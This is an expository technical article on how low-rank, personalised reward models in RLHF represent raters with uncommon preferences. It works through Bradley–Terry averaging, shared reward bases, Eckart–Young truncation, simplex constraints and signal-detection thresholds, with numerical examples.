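# How low-rank reward models treat raters with uncommon preferences

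## How a few shared reward directions represent many raters

A low-rank reward model estimates what many different people want from a chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. A rater can be a paid annotator, a user, or a simulated person. An ordinary reward model gives each response one score for everybody. A low-rank model gives each response a separate score for each rater, and it calculates these scores by combining a few shared components in proportions specific to that rater.

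A model with shared reward directions needs little data from each rater. But if a rater's preferences aren't a combination of those directions, the model uses the closest combination and treats the difference as noise.

### One reward for everyone

Most reward models start from the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and turns the gap between two rewards into a chance of winning:

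$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the difference between two responses' rewards into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. If they differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Training finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable by minimising the sum of $\log(1+e^{-\text{gap}})$ over all comparisons, where the gap is the winner's reward minus the loser's.

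Because the formula treats every choice as partly random, a single reward can fit disagreement between raters as if it were randomness. Suppose 80 of 100 raters pick a detailed response over a brief one 90% of the time, and the other 20 pick the brief one 90% of the time. In the pooled data, the detailed response wins 74% of the time, so the best single reward scores it about 1.05 higher than the brief one. This matches the pooled data exactly, but it predicts that the 20 raters will pick the detailed response 74% of the time, when they actually pick it 10% of the time.

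In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove the general version: the fit that minimises the loss is the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the population. They also prove that the parameters of the single reward differ from those of a group's own reward by at least $\epsilon(1-\eta)/(4D)$, where $\eta$ is the group's share, $D$ bounds the size of the reward's input features, and $\epsilon$ measures how far the group's choices stand apart. This lower bound rises as a group gets smaller or more distinctive. However, the proof needs $\epsilon$ to be positive, which holds only if the group is further from some other group than all the remaining groups are, so it does not cover a mildly unusual group.

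The averaging amounts to a voting rule. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that with unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses exactly by their Borda score, the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. Borda scores favour responses that nearly everyone finds acceptable over responses with strong support and strong opposition.

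### Rewards as directions

To score a text, a reward model first uses a neural network to convert the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar content or style tend to get similar embeddings. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the best-known low-rank model, uses embeddings of 4,096 numbers, taken from the next-to-last layer of an existing reward model and left unchanged.

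Rater $u$'s reward is a weighted sum of the entries of the embedding $e(x,y)$, $r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top \theta_u$, where the weights $\theta_u$ form the rater's reward vector. Moving a response in the direction of $\theta_u$ raises its reward, and moving it at right angles to $\theta_u$ leaves the reward unchanged. A comparison depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so with $\Delta = e(x,y^+) - e(x,y^-)$, rater $u$ prefers $y^+$ with probability $\sigma(\Delta^\top\theta_u)$.

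For example, suppose there are three entries, which measure detail, formality and humour (real entries don't have such clear meanings). A rater with $\theta_u = (1, 0, 2)$ likes detail, likes humour twice as much, and has no view on formality. If two responses differ only by one unit of humour, this rater picks the funnier one with probability $\sigma(2)$, or about 88%.

The ordinary reward model gives every rater the same vector, the population direction, which best fits all the raters' comparisons together. At the other extreme, each rater could have a vector fitted only to their own comparisons.

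### Why raters share a basis

Fitting a separate vector for each rater requires a lot of data. In PRISM, 1,500 participants from 75 countries gave feedback on conversations with chatbots. Bose and colleagues' split of it had an average of 3.84 training comparisons per rater, while each rater's vector had 4,096 unknown numbers. The case for sharing directions is weaker when there is far more data per rater. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on datasets of 53,000 to 333,000 samples from only five to eight raters each. A separate model per rater was a strong baseline, which the best sharing method beat by up to 6%. They consider PRISM too small for modelling individual raters well.

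The solution comes from recommender systems, which suggest films or products. The raters and items form a large table of scores, nearly all of it unknown, and each rater has compared only a few pairs. *Preference Completion* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) assumes that the table has low rank, on the intuition that people base their preferences on a small set of features that all items share. In a table of rank $K$, every row is a mixture of the same $K$ rows. For $N$ raters and $M$ items, the paper shows that about $K(1+M/N)$ comparisons per rater are necessary, and that this number times a squared logarithm is enough. Modelling each rater separately would take about $KM\log M$ comparisons per rater. With 10,000 raters, 1,000 items and $K=5$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the shared model needs five or six comparisons per rater, while separate models need 5,000.

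The guarantee does not ensure accuracy for unusual raters. It bounds the error averaged over all raters, so the error for a few can be large while the average stays small. It also measures error relative to the best table of limited complexity, so errors in that best table are not counted.

### The factorization, step by step

Language models have no fixed list of items, since the possible responses are practically endless. Bose and colleagues therefore apply the low-rank idea to a function of the embedding instead of to the columns of a table. In the version that they test, the model has $K$ shared directions $v_1,\dots,v_K$, each as long as the embedding. Side by side they form the shared basis $V$, and every rater's reward vector is a mixture of them:

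$$\theta_u = V w_u = w_{u,1}v_1 + \dots + w_{u,K}v_K$$

To score a response, the model computes a score for each shared direction, $e(x,y)^\top v_k$, and adds these scores using the rater's weights $w_u$. Bose and colleagues train on 643 PRISM raters. A separate vector for each rater would take about 2.6 million numbers, while with $K=8$ the shared directions and all the raters' weights take about 38,000.

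Training fits $V$ and all the weights at once, by the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\min_{V,\,\{w_u\}} \; \sum_{u} \frac{1}{|D_u|} \sum_{\Delta \in D_u} \log\!\big(1+e^{-\Delta^\top V w_u}\big), \qquad w_{u,k}\ge 0,\;\; \sum_k w_{u,k}=1$$

$D_u$ is the set of rater $u$'s comparisons. Dividing by its size weights every rater equally, however many comparisons they made. Other versions skip this step. For example, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) averages over all comparisons in one pool, so raters who made more comparisons count for more.

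The condition on the right is the simplex constraint. It makes $\theta_u$ a weighted average of the shared directions, so no rater can put a negative weight on one of them. With $K=1$, every rater's weight is 1, so the model can't personalise at all. Eldagla and colleagues show this on simulated raters built to disagree. With one direction, a simplex model predicted the winner in 51% of comparisons held out of training, which is chance, while a model with signed weights reached 89%. The simplex model caught up at $K=2$, where it can hold a direction and its opposite as two separate columns. In principle, the simplex constraint requires only one extra column, since $K+1$ corners placed far enough apart can enclose any bounded set of reward vectors in $K$ dimensions.

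When the weights are signed, the data determine the space that the columns of $V$ span, but not the individual columns. Replacing $V$ by $VR$ and $w_u$ by $R^{-1}w_u$, for any invertible matrix $R$, can change every column without changing any prediction. The columns therefore can't be read as human traits. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) does present its bases as styles such as conciseness or formality, but it keeps the $K$ bases and the simplex weights. For an unusual rater, the space that the columns span matters more than how any one column is interpreted.

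When a new rater arrives, the model keeps $V$ frozen and fits only that rater's $K$ weights, using the same loss on their few comparisons. This makes quick adaptation possible, but it also prevents a new rater from adding a direction.

Other models vary the scheme. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives each rater an ideal point in a learned space and scores a response by how close it comes to that point. The ideal point is a mixture of $K$ prototype points that all raters share, with nonnegative weights that sum to one, so a new rater again needs only $K$ weights. In a second variant, the prototypes are functions of the prompt, and an inner product replaces the distance. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) drops these constraints on the weights and penalises large weights instead. Training starts from the dominant patterns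 in the table of raters' choices, found by singular value decomposition, which breaks the table into patterns and ranks them by how much of it each explains. A new rater then answers 10 to 20 questions, which the method selects for what they reveal about the rater's weights.

### What no mixture can reproduce

Take a rater's true reward vector $\theta_u$ and subtract the nearest mixture of the shared directions. What remains is the off-basis part:

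$$\theta_u^{\perp} = \theta_u - V w_u^{*}, \qquad w_u^{*} = \arg\min_{w}\lVert \theta_u - Vw\rVert$$

The minimum is taken over the weights the model allows. Suppose the shared directions in the toy case are detail, $(1,0,0)$, and formality, $(0,1,0)$. For the rater with $\theta_u=(1,0,2)$, the nearest mixture is $(1,0,0)$ and the off-basis part is $(0,0,2)$, which is the rater's entire taste for humour. When two responses differ only by one unit of humour, the rater picks the funnier one 88% of the time, but the model predicts 50%. The error is larger when the funnier response is also one unit less detailed: the rater picks it 73% of the time, and the model predicts 27%. The model treats each such choice as unlikely noise. More comparisons from this rater do not correct this, because they only make the estimated weights on detail and formality more precise.

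The formula is a simplification, because training maximises the probability of the observed choices and the distance between vectors matters only indirectly. If funny responses tend to be informal, a model with signed weights can give this rater a negative weight on formality and so predict some of their choices. Leaving out the off-basis part of a rater's preferences does not worsen the fit if the responses being compared never differ along it.

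The residual error is the whole gap between a rater's true preferences and the fitted ones, so it includes both the off-basis part and the error from having too little data. Kang (2026) addresses only the error from too little data in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, proving that learning under this scheme reaches its best possible rate if and only if the raters' weight vectors together span the reward directions that can change which response is best. Each of these directions must be present among the raters, but in the long run it need not be common. The theorem assumes that every rater's true reward is a mixture of the shared components, which sets the off-basis part to zero.

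*APLaud* (2026) personalises the language model itself instead of a reward. It adds a small correction for each user to the shared factors, to cover behaviour that those factors represent poorly. According to its appendix, a shared subspace suits users best when they differ mainly in how they mix the same directions and how strongly they do so.

### Three meanings of "minority"

Papers on this subject use "minority" to mean a group with a small share of the population, a group with few comparisons, or the group with the lowest reward. Chakraborty and colleagues use the first meaning, which is easily confused with the second. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025), which fits shared directions to groups instead of individuals, distinguishes a "statistical minority", which is small, from a "reward minority", which has the lowest reward. But its notation sets the number of comparisons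 from a group equal to the number of its members.

The remaining meaning is rare preferences. Dong and colleagues count a rater as a minority when the majority vote predicts that rater's choices less than half the time. This test misses some cases. In P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset of six raters with opposed tastes, every comparison has at least one dissenting rater, but the majority vote still predicts each rater's choices 51% to 59% of the time, so none of them counts as a minority. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, use a graded measure called the support rate, which is how common a rater's preferences are among the raters in the training data. They stress that the support rate need not follow demographic lines. They too mix the meanings when they explain the problem, describing raters with rare preferences as people who also supply fewer or noisier comparisons.

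For a low-rank reward model, a minority rater is someone whose pattern of preferences few others in the data share, whatever group the rater belongs to. The population direction works well for someone from a small country who likes what most people like. It also works well for someone with common preferences who has made only four comparisons. A rater with 500 comparisons and preferences that nobody else shares has provided plenty of data, but a shared basis may still be unable to represent those preferences.

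### Two causes of error

A reward model can represent a minority rater poorly because its basis is too small. If the raters' reward vectors together need ten directions and $K$ is five, no training method can fully capture every rater's preferences.

The loss can also make a reward model less accurate for raters with uncommon preferences, even when the model could represent those preferences. Zhao and colleagues found lower accuracy for raters with lower support rates in three personalised reward models, none of which restricts raters to linear mixtures of $K$ fixed directions. They attribute this to summing the Bradley–Terry loss over the whole dataset, so that common preferences affect the parameters more often and more consistently than rare ones. Their evidence does not isolate this cause, because by their account raters with rare preferences also tend to have less data, and of lower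 quality.

In a low-rank model the causes compound each other, because the loss also determines which $K$ directions go into $V$. When directions are scarce, they go to the common preferences, and in simple cases the best fit provably leaves out a small group's direction entirely. Reweighting the loss towards minority raters at the same $K$ helps to tell the causes apart. If their accuracy rises and everyone else's falls, the directions were scarce. If their accuracy rises and everyone else's barely falls, $K$ directions were enough to represent the minority raters too, but the original loss left that capacity unused.

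## Why the best low-rank fit drops a small group's direction

Suppose every rater has made unlimited comparisons, so we know each rater's reward vector exactly. Any remaining error then comes from having too few directions in the basis. If the fit minimises squared distance, the Eckart–Young theorem (1936) determines which directions the best basis contains, and a small group's direction is often not among them.

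### Which directions the best fit keeps

The raters' reward vectors form a matrix $\Theta$, with one row per rater and one column per embedding entry. A model with $K$ shared directions and unrestricted weights replaces $\Theta$ with a matrix of rank at most $K$. Carl Eckart and Gale Young proved that the closest such matrix, in total squared distance, keeps the $K$ patterns with the largest singular values in $\Theta$'s singular value decomposition and deletes the rest.

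The reasoning is short. For a given basis, the best approximation of a rater's vector is its perpendicular projection onto the space that the basis spans. By Pythagoras, the vector's squared length is then the sum of a part that the projection keeps and a part that it loses. The total squared length of all the vectors is fixed, so the basis that loses least is the one that keeps most. A direction $v$ of length 1 keeps

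$$\sum_u (\theta_u^\top v)^2 = v^\top G\, v, \qquad G = \Theta^\top\Theta.$$

The best $K$ directions are the eigenvectors of $G$ with the $K$ largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the total squared weight that all raters put on that direction, and its square root is the singular value.

If $n$ raters all put weight $s$ on a direction that nobody else cares about, they give it a total of $ns^2$. A group's influence is therefore proportional to its size and to the square of its strength of preference. Ten raters with strength 3 (total 90) outweigh 80 raters with strength 1 (total 80). Small groups that share one unusual taste add to the same total, even if they differ in everything else. Squaring removes the sign of a preference, so raters who love humour and raters who hate it both help to keep the humour direction in the fit.

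### A worked example

Take the toy embedding from before, whose three entries measure detail, formality and humour. Of 100 raters, 45 have the reward vector $(1,1,0)$, so they like detail and formality. Another 45 have $(1,-1,0)$, so they like detail and dislike formality. The last 10 have $(1,0,2)$: they like detail as much as everyone else does, have no view on formality, and like humour twice as much as detail. Then

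$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 & 20 \\ 0 & 90 & 0 \\ 20 & 0 & 40 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All 100 raters have a squared weight of 1 on detail, 90 have a squared weight of 1 on formality, and the 10 minority raters each have a squared weight of $2^2$ on humour. The off-diagonal entry is 20 because the 10 raters who like humour also like detail ($10 \times 1 \times 2$).

The eigenvalues are about 106.1, 90 and 33.9. The largest belongs to $(0.96, 0, 0.29)$, which is mostly detail, and the next to $(0,1,0)$, which is formality. A model with $K=2$ keeps these and drops $(-0.29, 0, 0.96)$, which is mostly humour. Projecting each rater's vector onto the two directions that remain gives the fitted vectors:

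| Raters | True vector | Fitted vector | Squared length lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | (1, 1, 0) | (0.92, 1, 0.28) | 4% |
| 45 | (1, −1, 0) | (0.92, −1, 0.28) | 4% |
| 10 | (1, 0, 2) | (1.47, 0, 0.45) | 53% |

The fit understates the minority raters' preference for humour by more than three quarters and overstates their preference for detail by almost half. It also gives the majority raters a slight preference for humour that they don't have.

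If two responses differ by $(1,0,-1)$, the first has one more unit of detail and one less unit of humour. A minority rater's true reward gap is $1-2=-1$, so they choose the first response with probability $\sigma(-1)$, about 27%. The fitted gap is $1.47-0.45=1.03$, which gives about 74%. For a majority rater, the true probability is 73% and the fitted probability is 65%. The model therefore predicts that the ten raters who care most about humour are the most likely to choose the less funny response.

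### When the groups share nothing

Suppose instead that the minority raters care only about humour and have the vector $(0,0,2)$, while the majority vectors stay the same. If $n$ of the 100 raters are in the minority, detail and formality each have a total squared weight of $100-n$, and humour has $4n$. With $K=2$, the best fit drops humour when $4n < 100-n$, or $n < 20$. Every minority rater's fitted vector is then $(0,0,0)$, so the model predicts a 50% chance that they prefer either response in any pair.

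Once the minority has more than 20 raters, the best fit represents it perfectly and drops one direction in the detail–formality plane. Every direction in that plane has the same total, so the choice of direction affects only how the loss is divided among majority raters. If the fit drops formality, each majority rater loses half of their squared length. If it drops $(1,1,0)$, half of the majority raters lose all of their squared length and the other half lose none.

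If the minority's preference has strength $s$ instead of 2, the fit keeps its direction only when the minority's share of raters is above $1/(1+s^2)$. That threshold is half of all raters for a minority that feels as strongly about its one direction as the majority does about each of its own, and a tenth for a minority that feels three times as strongly.

The abrupt switch is a feature of the disjoint case. When the minority shares the majority's taste for detail, the dropped direction turns gradually as the minority grows, and the loss moves gradually from one group to the other. These are the shares of squared length lost at $K=2$, with the rest of the raters split evenly between the two majority vectors:

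| Minority share of raters | Minority (1, 0, 2) | Its majority | Minority (0, 0, 2) | Its majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | under 0.1% | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 69% | 0.7% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 53% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| 15% | 33% | 11% | 100% | 0% |
| 25% | 10% | 25% | 0% | 50% on average |

Even for a very small overlapping minority, the fit keeps about a fifth of the squared length of the group's preference direction, because that fifth lies along detail, which everyone likes. The fit loses the part that makes these raters unusual.

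With $K=3$ there is no loss in any of these cases. The argument applies only when the model has fewer directions than the preferences need, so its importance depends on how many directions real preferences need. If the majority's tastes spread over many directions, each with more total weight than the minority's, the best fit includes the minority's direction only when $K$ is large enough to include all of those as well.

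### From squared distance to choices

Squared distance between vectors only approximates the Bradley–Terry loss that training minimises. For a pair of responses with embedding difference $\Delta$ and a small reward gap, replacing the true vector $\theta_u$ with the fitted vector $\hat\theta_u$ raises the expected loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\big(\Delta^\top(\theta_u-\hat\theta_u)\big)^2.$$

If the responses vary equally in every direction, the average of this over many pairs is proportional to the squared distance, and the Eckart–Young argument still applies. Otherwise, the fit gives more weight to directions in which the responses vary more, so it can drop even a fairly large group's taste for humour when few of the compared responses are funny.

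The approximation also overstates the weight of strong preferences. If the model misses a preference completely and predicts 50%, the extra loss per comparison is 0.11 when the true reward gap is 1, 0.33 when it is 2, and 0.60 when it is 4, and it can never exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69. A gap of 2 therefore adds about three times as much loss as a gap of 1, whereas the squared rule gives four times as much. In the disjoint example, if each pair of responses differs by one unit along a single axis, dropping humour adds less loss than dropping formality until the minority has about 25 raters, compared with 20 under the approximation. A small group with intense preferences is therefore easier to drop under the real training loss than the theorem suggests.

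### The majority–minority theorem

Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, prove a general version of the disjoint case for recommender systems. Their matrix has a row for each rater, a column for each item, and nonnegative ratings as entries. In a reward model, the columns are embedding entries instead of items, but truncation works the same way.

They define a majority–minority matrix as one in which both the raters and the items split into two groups. Majority raters give zero to every minority item, minority raters give zero to every majority item, and nobody gives zero to everything. After reordering, the matrix has two blocks:

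$$R = \begin{pmatrix} R_{\text{maj}} & 0 \\ 0 & R_{\text{min}} \end{pmatrix}$$

The theorem also assumes a singular-value gap: the smallest nonzero singular value of the majority block must be larger than the largest singular value of the minority block. In the simplest illustration, two popular items have $m_{\text{maj}}$ fans each, two niche items have $m_{\text{min}}$ fans each, and every fan gives a rating of 1. The singular values are then $\sqrt{m_{\text{maj}}}$ and $\sqrt{m_{\text{min}}}$, so the gap exists when each popular item has more fans than each niche item. The definition does not require the majority to have more members, because a smaller group with much stronger ratings could have the larger singular values.

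The recommender truncates the matrix by keeping only the singular values above a threshold $\alpha$, which represents the platform's limited capacity to explore what raters like. If $\alpha$ lies inside the gap, every majority rater gets their favourite item, and every minority rater gets an item they rate zero.

The proof uses the fact that the singular value decomposition of a matrix with two blocks is the decompositions of the blocks put together. Because of the gap, all of the majority's singular values are larger than any of the minority's, and the threshold falls between them. The truncated matrix therefore contains the exact majority block and zeros everywhere else. A minority rater's row is all zeros, so every item ties for first place. The recommender breaks ties in favour of the most popular item, which is a majority item.

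Truncation erases the minority's preferences, but the rating of exactly zero comes from the tie-breaking rule. If the recommender broke ties at random, some minority raters would get a niche item by chance. A low-rank reward model has no tie-breaking rule and would give a rater whose preferences were erased the same reward for every response, so a chatbot trained on that reward would learn nothing about that rater.

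The gap is also a strong assumption, because it requires every direction within the majority, including its least common taste, to outweigh every direction within the minority. If the majority has niche tastes, a truncation can drop some of them and keep the minority's main direction. In a reward model that fixes $K$ in advance, the theorem's outcome follows when $K$ equals the rank of the majority block. If $K$ were larger, the extra directions would go to the minority, largest first.

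Fedorova and colleagues extend the result to groups whose tastes overlap. Ratings now lie between 0 and 1, and a rater belongs to the minority if their favourite item is a niche one, whatever else they like. The proof bounds how far the leading singular directions can rotate when the niche columns are present, and so shows that the truncated matrix is close to one with those columns set to zero. Closeness is measured by

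$$\Delta_R = \frac{4\sqrt{2}\;\kappa\, M^{3/2}}{\sigma^2},$$

where $M$ is the number of items, $\kappa$ is the largest total rating of any niche item, and $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the popular columns. Each majority rater must rate their favourites above everything else by more than $\Delta_R$, and each minority rater must rate at least one popular item above $\Delta_R$. Majority raters then get one of their favourites, and minority raters get a popular item that is not their favourite, though they may like it somewhat.

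These conditions hold only for very rare tastes. Ratings can't differ by more than 1, so $\Delta_R$ must be below 1. With 100 items, this requires $\sigma^2$ to exceed $\kappa$ by a factor of more than 5,600. If ten raters give the best-liked niche item a 1 and nobody else rates it, there must be more than 56,000 raters in total. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the worked example shows a heavy loss for a group that makes up 10% of raters. However, the theorem doesn't establish such a loss for overlapping groups of that size.

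The paper also considers incomplete data, where the recommender looks for the lowest-rank matrix that matches the observed ratings. In one example with ten raters and ten items, two raters each like a single item that nobody else likes. If those two ratings are missing from the 100, the sparsest lowest-rank solution sets both to zero. Other solutions of the same rank can fill them in differently, so this outcome is not certain.

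Most of the paper is about what users can do in response. If a group of majority raters deliberately rate a niche item $\eta$, the squared length of that item's column rises by $\eta^2$ for each participant. Under further conditions, this lifts the column's direction above the threshold, and the raters who like only that item then receive it. The mechanism is the same as in the worked example, but the extra weight on the direction comes from people who don't hold the preference.

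Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where readers log books. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on data from 85,238 readers to choose which two of four young-adult books from 2015 each reader had shelved. On 21,310 other readers, it got at least one book right 98.8% of the time. But when it had to choose between niche and popular books, it often missed the niche ones. It picked each of ten target books for between 7% and 58% of the readers who had shelved that book.

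They then altered the training data so that 80% of the readers who had shelved a bestseller had also shelved one of the target books and read some of the target authors' earlier books. Models trained on the altered data picked the target books for at least 90% of the readers who had shelved them. The share of all readers for whom both picks were correct fell from 66.9% to between 64.0% and 65.1%. Each target book had only 10 to 26 test readers, and the simulated campaign was very large. The experiment shows that popular tastes can crowd out rare ones in a trained recommender, but it doesn't test whether low rank is the reason, because the language model doesn't truncate a matrix to a fixed rank.

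### Averaging per rater or per comparison

The matrix $G$ above weights every rater equally, as the loss of Bose and colleagues does. The pooled loss of Eldagla and colleagues multiplies each rater's contribution to $G$ by the number of comparisons that rater made. A group's total on a direction is then its number of comparisons times its squared strength, so a group with few members can have a large total if they made many comparisons.

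In the worked example, if each minority rater makes 40 comparisons and each majority rater makes 10, pooling reduces the minority's loss at $K=2$ from 53% of its squared length to 5% and raises the majority's from 4% to 30%. If minority raters make 10 each and majority raters 40, the minority loses 75% and the majority 0.2%. With averaging per rater, the minority loses 53% and the majority 4% in both cases. A fourfold difference is realistic, since the number of held-out comparisons per rater ranges from 8 to 32 in Eldagla and colleagues' split of PRISM.

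Whether pooling helps minority raters therefore depends on how much data they supply. If they tend to supply less, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, pooling makes their loss worse. It would help if they were the most active raters. Averaging per rater removes this dependence, but the fit still favors the larger group because it has more raters. Only methods that weigh groups against each other, such as fair PCA, change that. With unlimited data and enough directions to represent everyone, these choices do not affect the best fit.

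### What the simplex constraint adds

The analysis so far allows negative weights. Under the simplex constraint, a rater's fitted vector must lie in the convex hull of the columns of $V$, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. With two columns this is a line segment, and with three it is a triangle.

The columns can sit anywhere, so the segment doesn't have to pass through the origin. With signed weights, the best fit captures the $K$ directions with the largest total squared weight, measured from zero. With the simplex constraint, $K$ columns can instead capture the average rater and the $K-1$ directions in which raters vary most around that average.

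This is a particular problem for a rater who dislikes what others like. In an example with only detail and formality, 45 raters have preferences $(1,1)$, 45 have $(1,-1)$ and 10 have $(-1,0)$, so the last ten dislike detail as much as the others like it. With signed weights, two directions represent everyone exactly, because a negative weight on the detail direction describes the last ten.

With the simplex constraint and two columns, the best fit is a segment along formality, from $(0.8,1)$ to $(0.8,-1)$, because the total squared spread around the average rater, $(0.8,0)$, is 90 along formality and 36 along detail. The fit places the ten raters at the segment's midpoint, which is the average rater. When one response has one more unit of detail than the other, these raters choose it 27% of the time, but the model predicts 69%.

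A third column can solve this, but its weight on detail must be $-1$ or less, because a weighted average of the columns can't be lower than the lowest value among them. No majority rater is on that side, so only the ten need this column. Training may instead use it to capture some other disagreement, and that is more likely when the group of dissenters is smaller.

The constraint also hurts the minority in the original example, where nobody dislikes what the others like. With two columns, the fit again replaces every rater who likes humour with the average rater, here $(1,0,0.2)$. These raters lose 65% of their squared length, compared with 53% without the constraint, while the majority's loss falls from 4% to 2%.

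The released LoRe code has an optional penalty that may add to the problem. Eldagla and colleagues, who switched it off for their comparison, say it pulls the columns towards the reward direction of the pretrained model that supplies the embeddings. The penalty would be largest for a column that points the opposite way, which is what a rater with reversed tastes needs.

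## When a shared basis helps a small group and when it hurts, given limited data

When each rater has made few comparisons, a separate reward vector for each one is mostly noise, and a shared basis removes much of that noise. For a rater with unusual preferences, the shared basis also removes part of the signal, so whether it helps them overall depends on how many comparisons they have made. With unlimited comparisons, separate vectors would be exact, and a shared basis could only lose information.

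### The trade-off for one rater

Take a rater who has made $n$ comparisons, and suppose the shared basis is already known. A separate model estimates all $d$ entries of the rater's reward vector. Each entry has an error with variance of about $c/n$, where $c$ is the noise level of a single comparison, so the total squared error is about $cd/n$. The shared model estimates only $K$ weights, which makes its noise smaller, but it never recovers the off-basis part $\theta_u^{\perp}$:

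$$\text{separate: } \frac{cd}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } \lVert\theta_u^{\perp}\rVert^2 + \frac{cK}{n}$$

Sharing therefore gives the smaller error as long as

$$\lVert\theta_u^{\perp}\rVert^2 < \frac{c(d-K)}{n}.$$

With $c=1$, $d=50$ and $K=5$, the limit on the right is 3.0 at 15 comparisons and 0.2 at 225. This table gives the squared errors for three raters whose off-basis parts have squared lengths of 0, 0.2 and 1:

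| Comparisons | Separate model | Shared, off-basis 0 | Shared, off-basis 0.2 | Shared, off-basis 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 225 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 1.02 |
| 900 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.01 |

At 15 comparisons, even the most unusual of these raters does better with the shared basis. At 225 comparisons, that rater's error with the shared basis is more than four times the error with a separate model, because the shared model's error stays near 1 while the separate model's error keeps falling as data per rater grows. An evaluation with a handful of comparisons per rater would show that sharing helps all three.

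A shared basis can be the best available model for a minority rater and still be much less accurate for that rater than for others. At 15 comparisons, the most unusual rater's error under the shared model is four times that of a rater whose preferences lie inside the basis, and at 225 comparisons it is 46 times as large.

These formulas are a linear approximation that treats each comparison as a noisy measurement of the reward gap, whereas a real comparison shows only which response won. If the entries of $\Delta$ have variance 1 and the choices are close to even, $c$ is about 4 under the Bradley–Terry model, and the limits become 12 and 0.8. Strong preferences raise $c$ further, because nearly certain choices add little information.

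The formula for the separate model also doesn't hold when $n$ is below $d$. With 15 comparisons and 50 entries, infinitely many vectors predict every choice perfectly. A practical separate model penalises long vectors, so with very little data it predicts something close to no preference. Predicting no preference gives a squared error equal to the squared length of $\theta_u$. The shared model has a lower error only if the part of $\theta_u$ inside the basis has a squared length above $cK/n$, which is 0.33 in this example. Sharing can therefore hurt a rater whose preferences lie almost entirely outside the basis, even at 15 comparisons, because the shared model fits that rater's weights to noise.

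The limit is far higher for real embeddings. With 4,096 entries, $K=8$ and the 3.84 training comparisons per rater in Bose and colleagues' split of PRISM, it exceeds 1,000 at $c=1$, so a separate model has no realistic chance of outperforming a shared one.

If several raters hold the same unusual preferences and the developer knows who they are, the developer can fit one vector to all their comparisons. Ten such raters with 15 comparisons each supply 150, which lowers the limit from 3.0 to 0.3. Mukherjee and colleagues claim that sharing directions helps small groups, and the trade-off supports their claim for groups with few comparisons and a small off-basis part.

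### Whether the data reveal the group's direction

The discussion so far has assumed a known basis. In practice, training must estimate the basis from the same noisy comparisons, and noise can hide a small group's direction even when $K$ is large enough to include it.

Suppose we estimate a vector of $d$ entries for each of $N$ raters separately, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every entry. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions along which these estimates vary most around the average rater. If a fraction $p$ of the raters differ from the rest by a vector $\delta$, this adds variance $p(1-p)\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ along that direction. But noise alone also produces directions that look important. Its true variance is the same in every direction, but its largest variance in a finite sample is about $\sigma^2(1+\sqrt{d/N})^2$, which is about 50% above $\sigma^2$ with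 50 entries and 1,000 raters.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved that a real direction emerges from this noise abruptly. They studied complex Gaussian data with many variables and many samples. Later work uses the spiked covariance model, in which, as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, each data point is a random amount of signal along one line plus noise in all directions. Below a critical signal strength, the eigenvalues look just as they would without the signal. Above it, one eigenvalue separates from the rest. *Covariance Matrix Estimation for the Cryo-EM Heterogeneity Problem* (2013) states the condition with the noise variance included, and for a group of raters it becomes

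$$p(1-p)\lVert\delta\rVert^2 > \sigma^2\sqrt{d/N}.$$

With $d=50$ and $N=1000$, a group of half the raters is visible if it differs from the others by at least about 0.95 noise standard deviations. A 5% group must differ by at least about 2.2 standard deviations, and a 1% group by about 4.8.

Just above the threshold, the fitted direction is still a poor match for the true one. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the squared cosine of the angle between them. In the notation used here, with $\gamma=d/N$ and $\beta=p(1-p)\lVert\delta\rVert^2/\sigma^2$, it is

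$$\frac{1-\gamma/\beta^2}{1+\gamma/\beta}.$$

For the 5% group, this is 0 at a difference of 2.2 standard deviations, 0.37 at 2.5, 0.65 at 3 and 0.86 at 4. For a group of half the raters, it is 0.95 at a difference of 2.5.

If a direction is below the threshold and could point anywhere, no method can reliably tell whether it exists or estimate it better than chance, according to *Sparse PCA* (2024). A developer would need other information, such as who belongs to the group. The threshold is sharp only in the limit where $d$ and $N$ grow together. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) shows that for fixed sizes, the chance of losing the direction rises gradually as the signal weakens.

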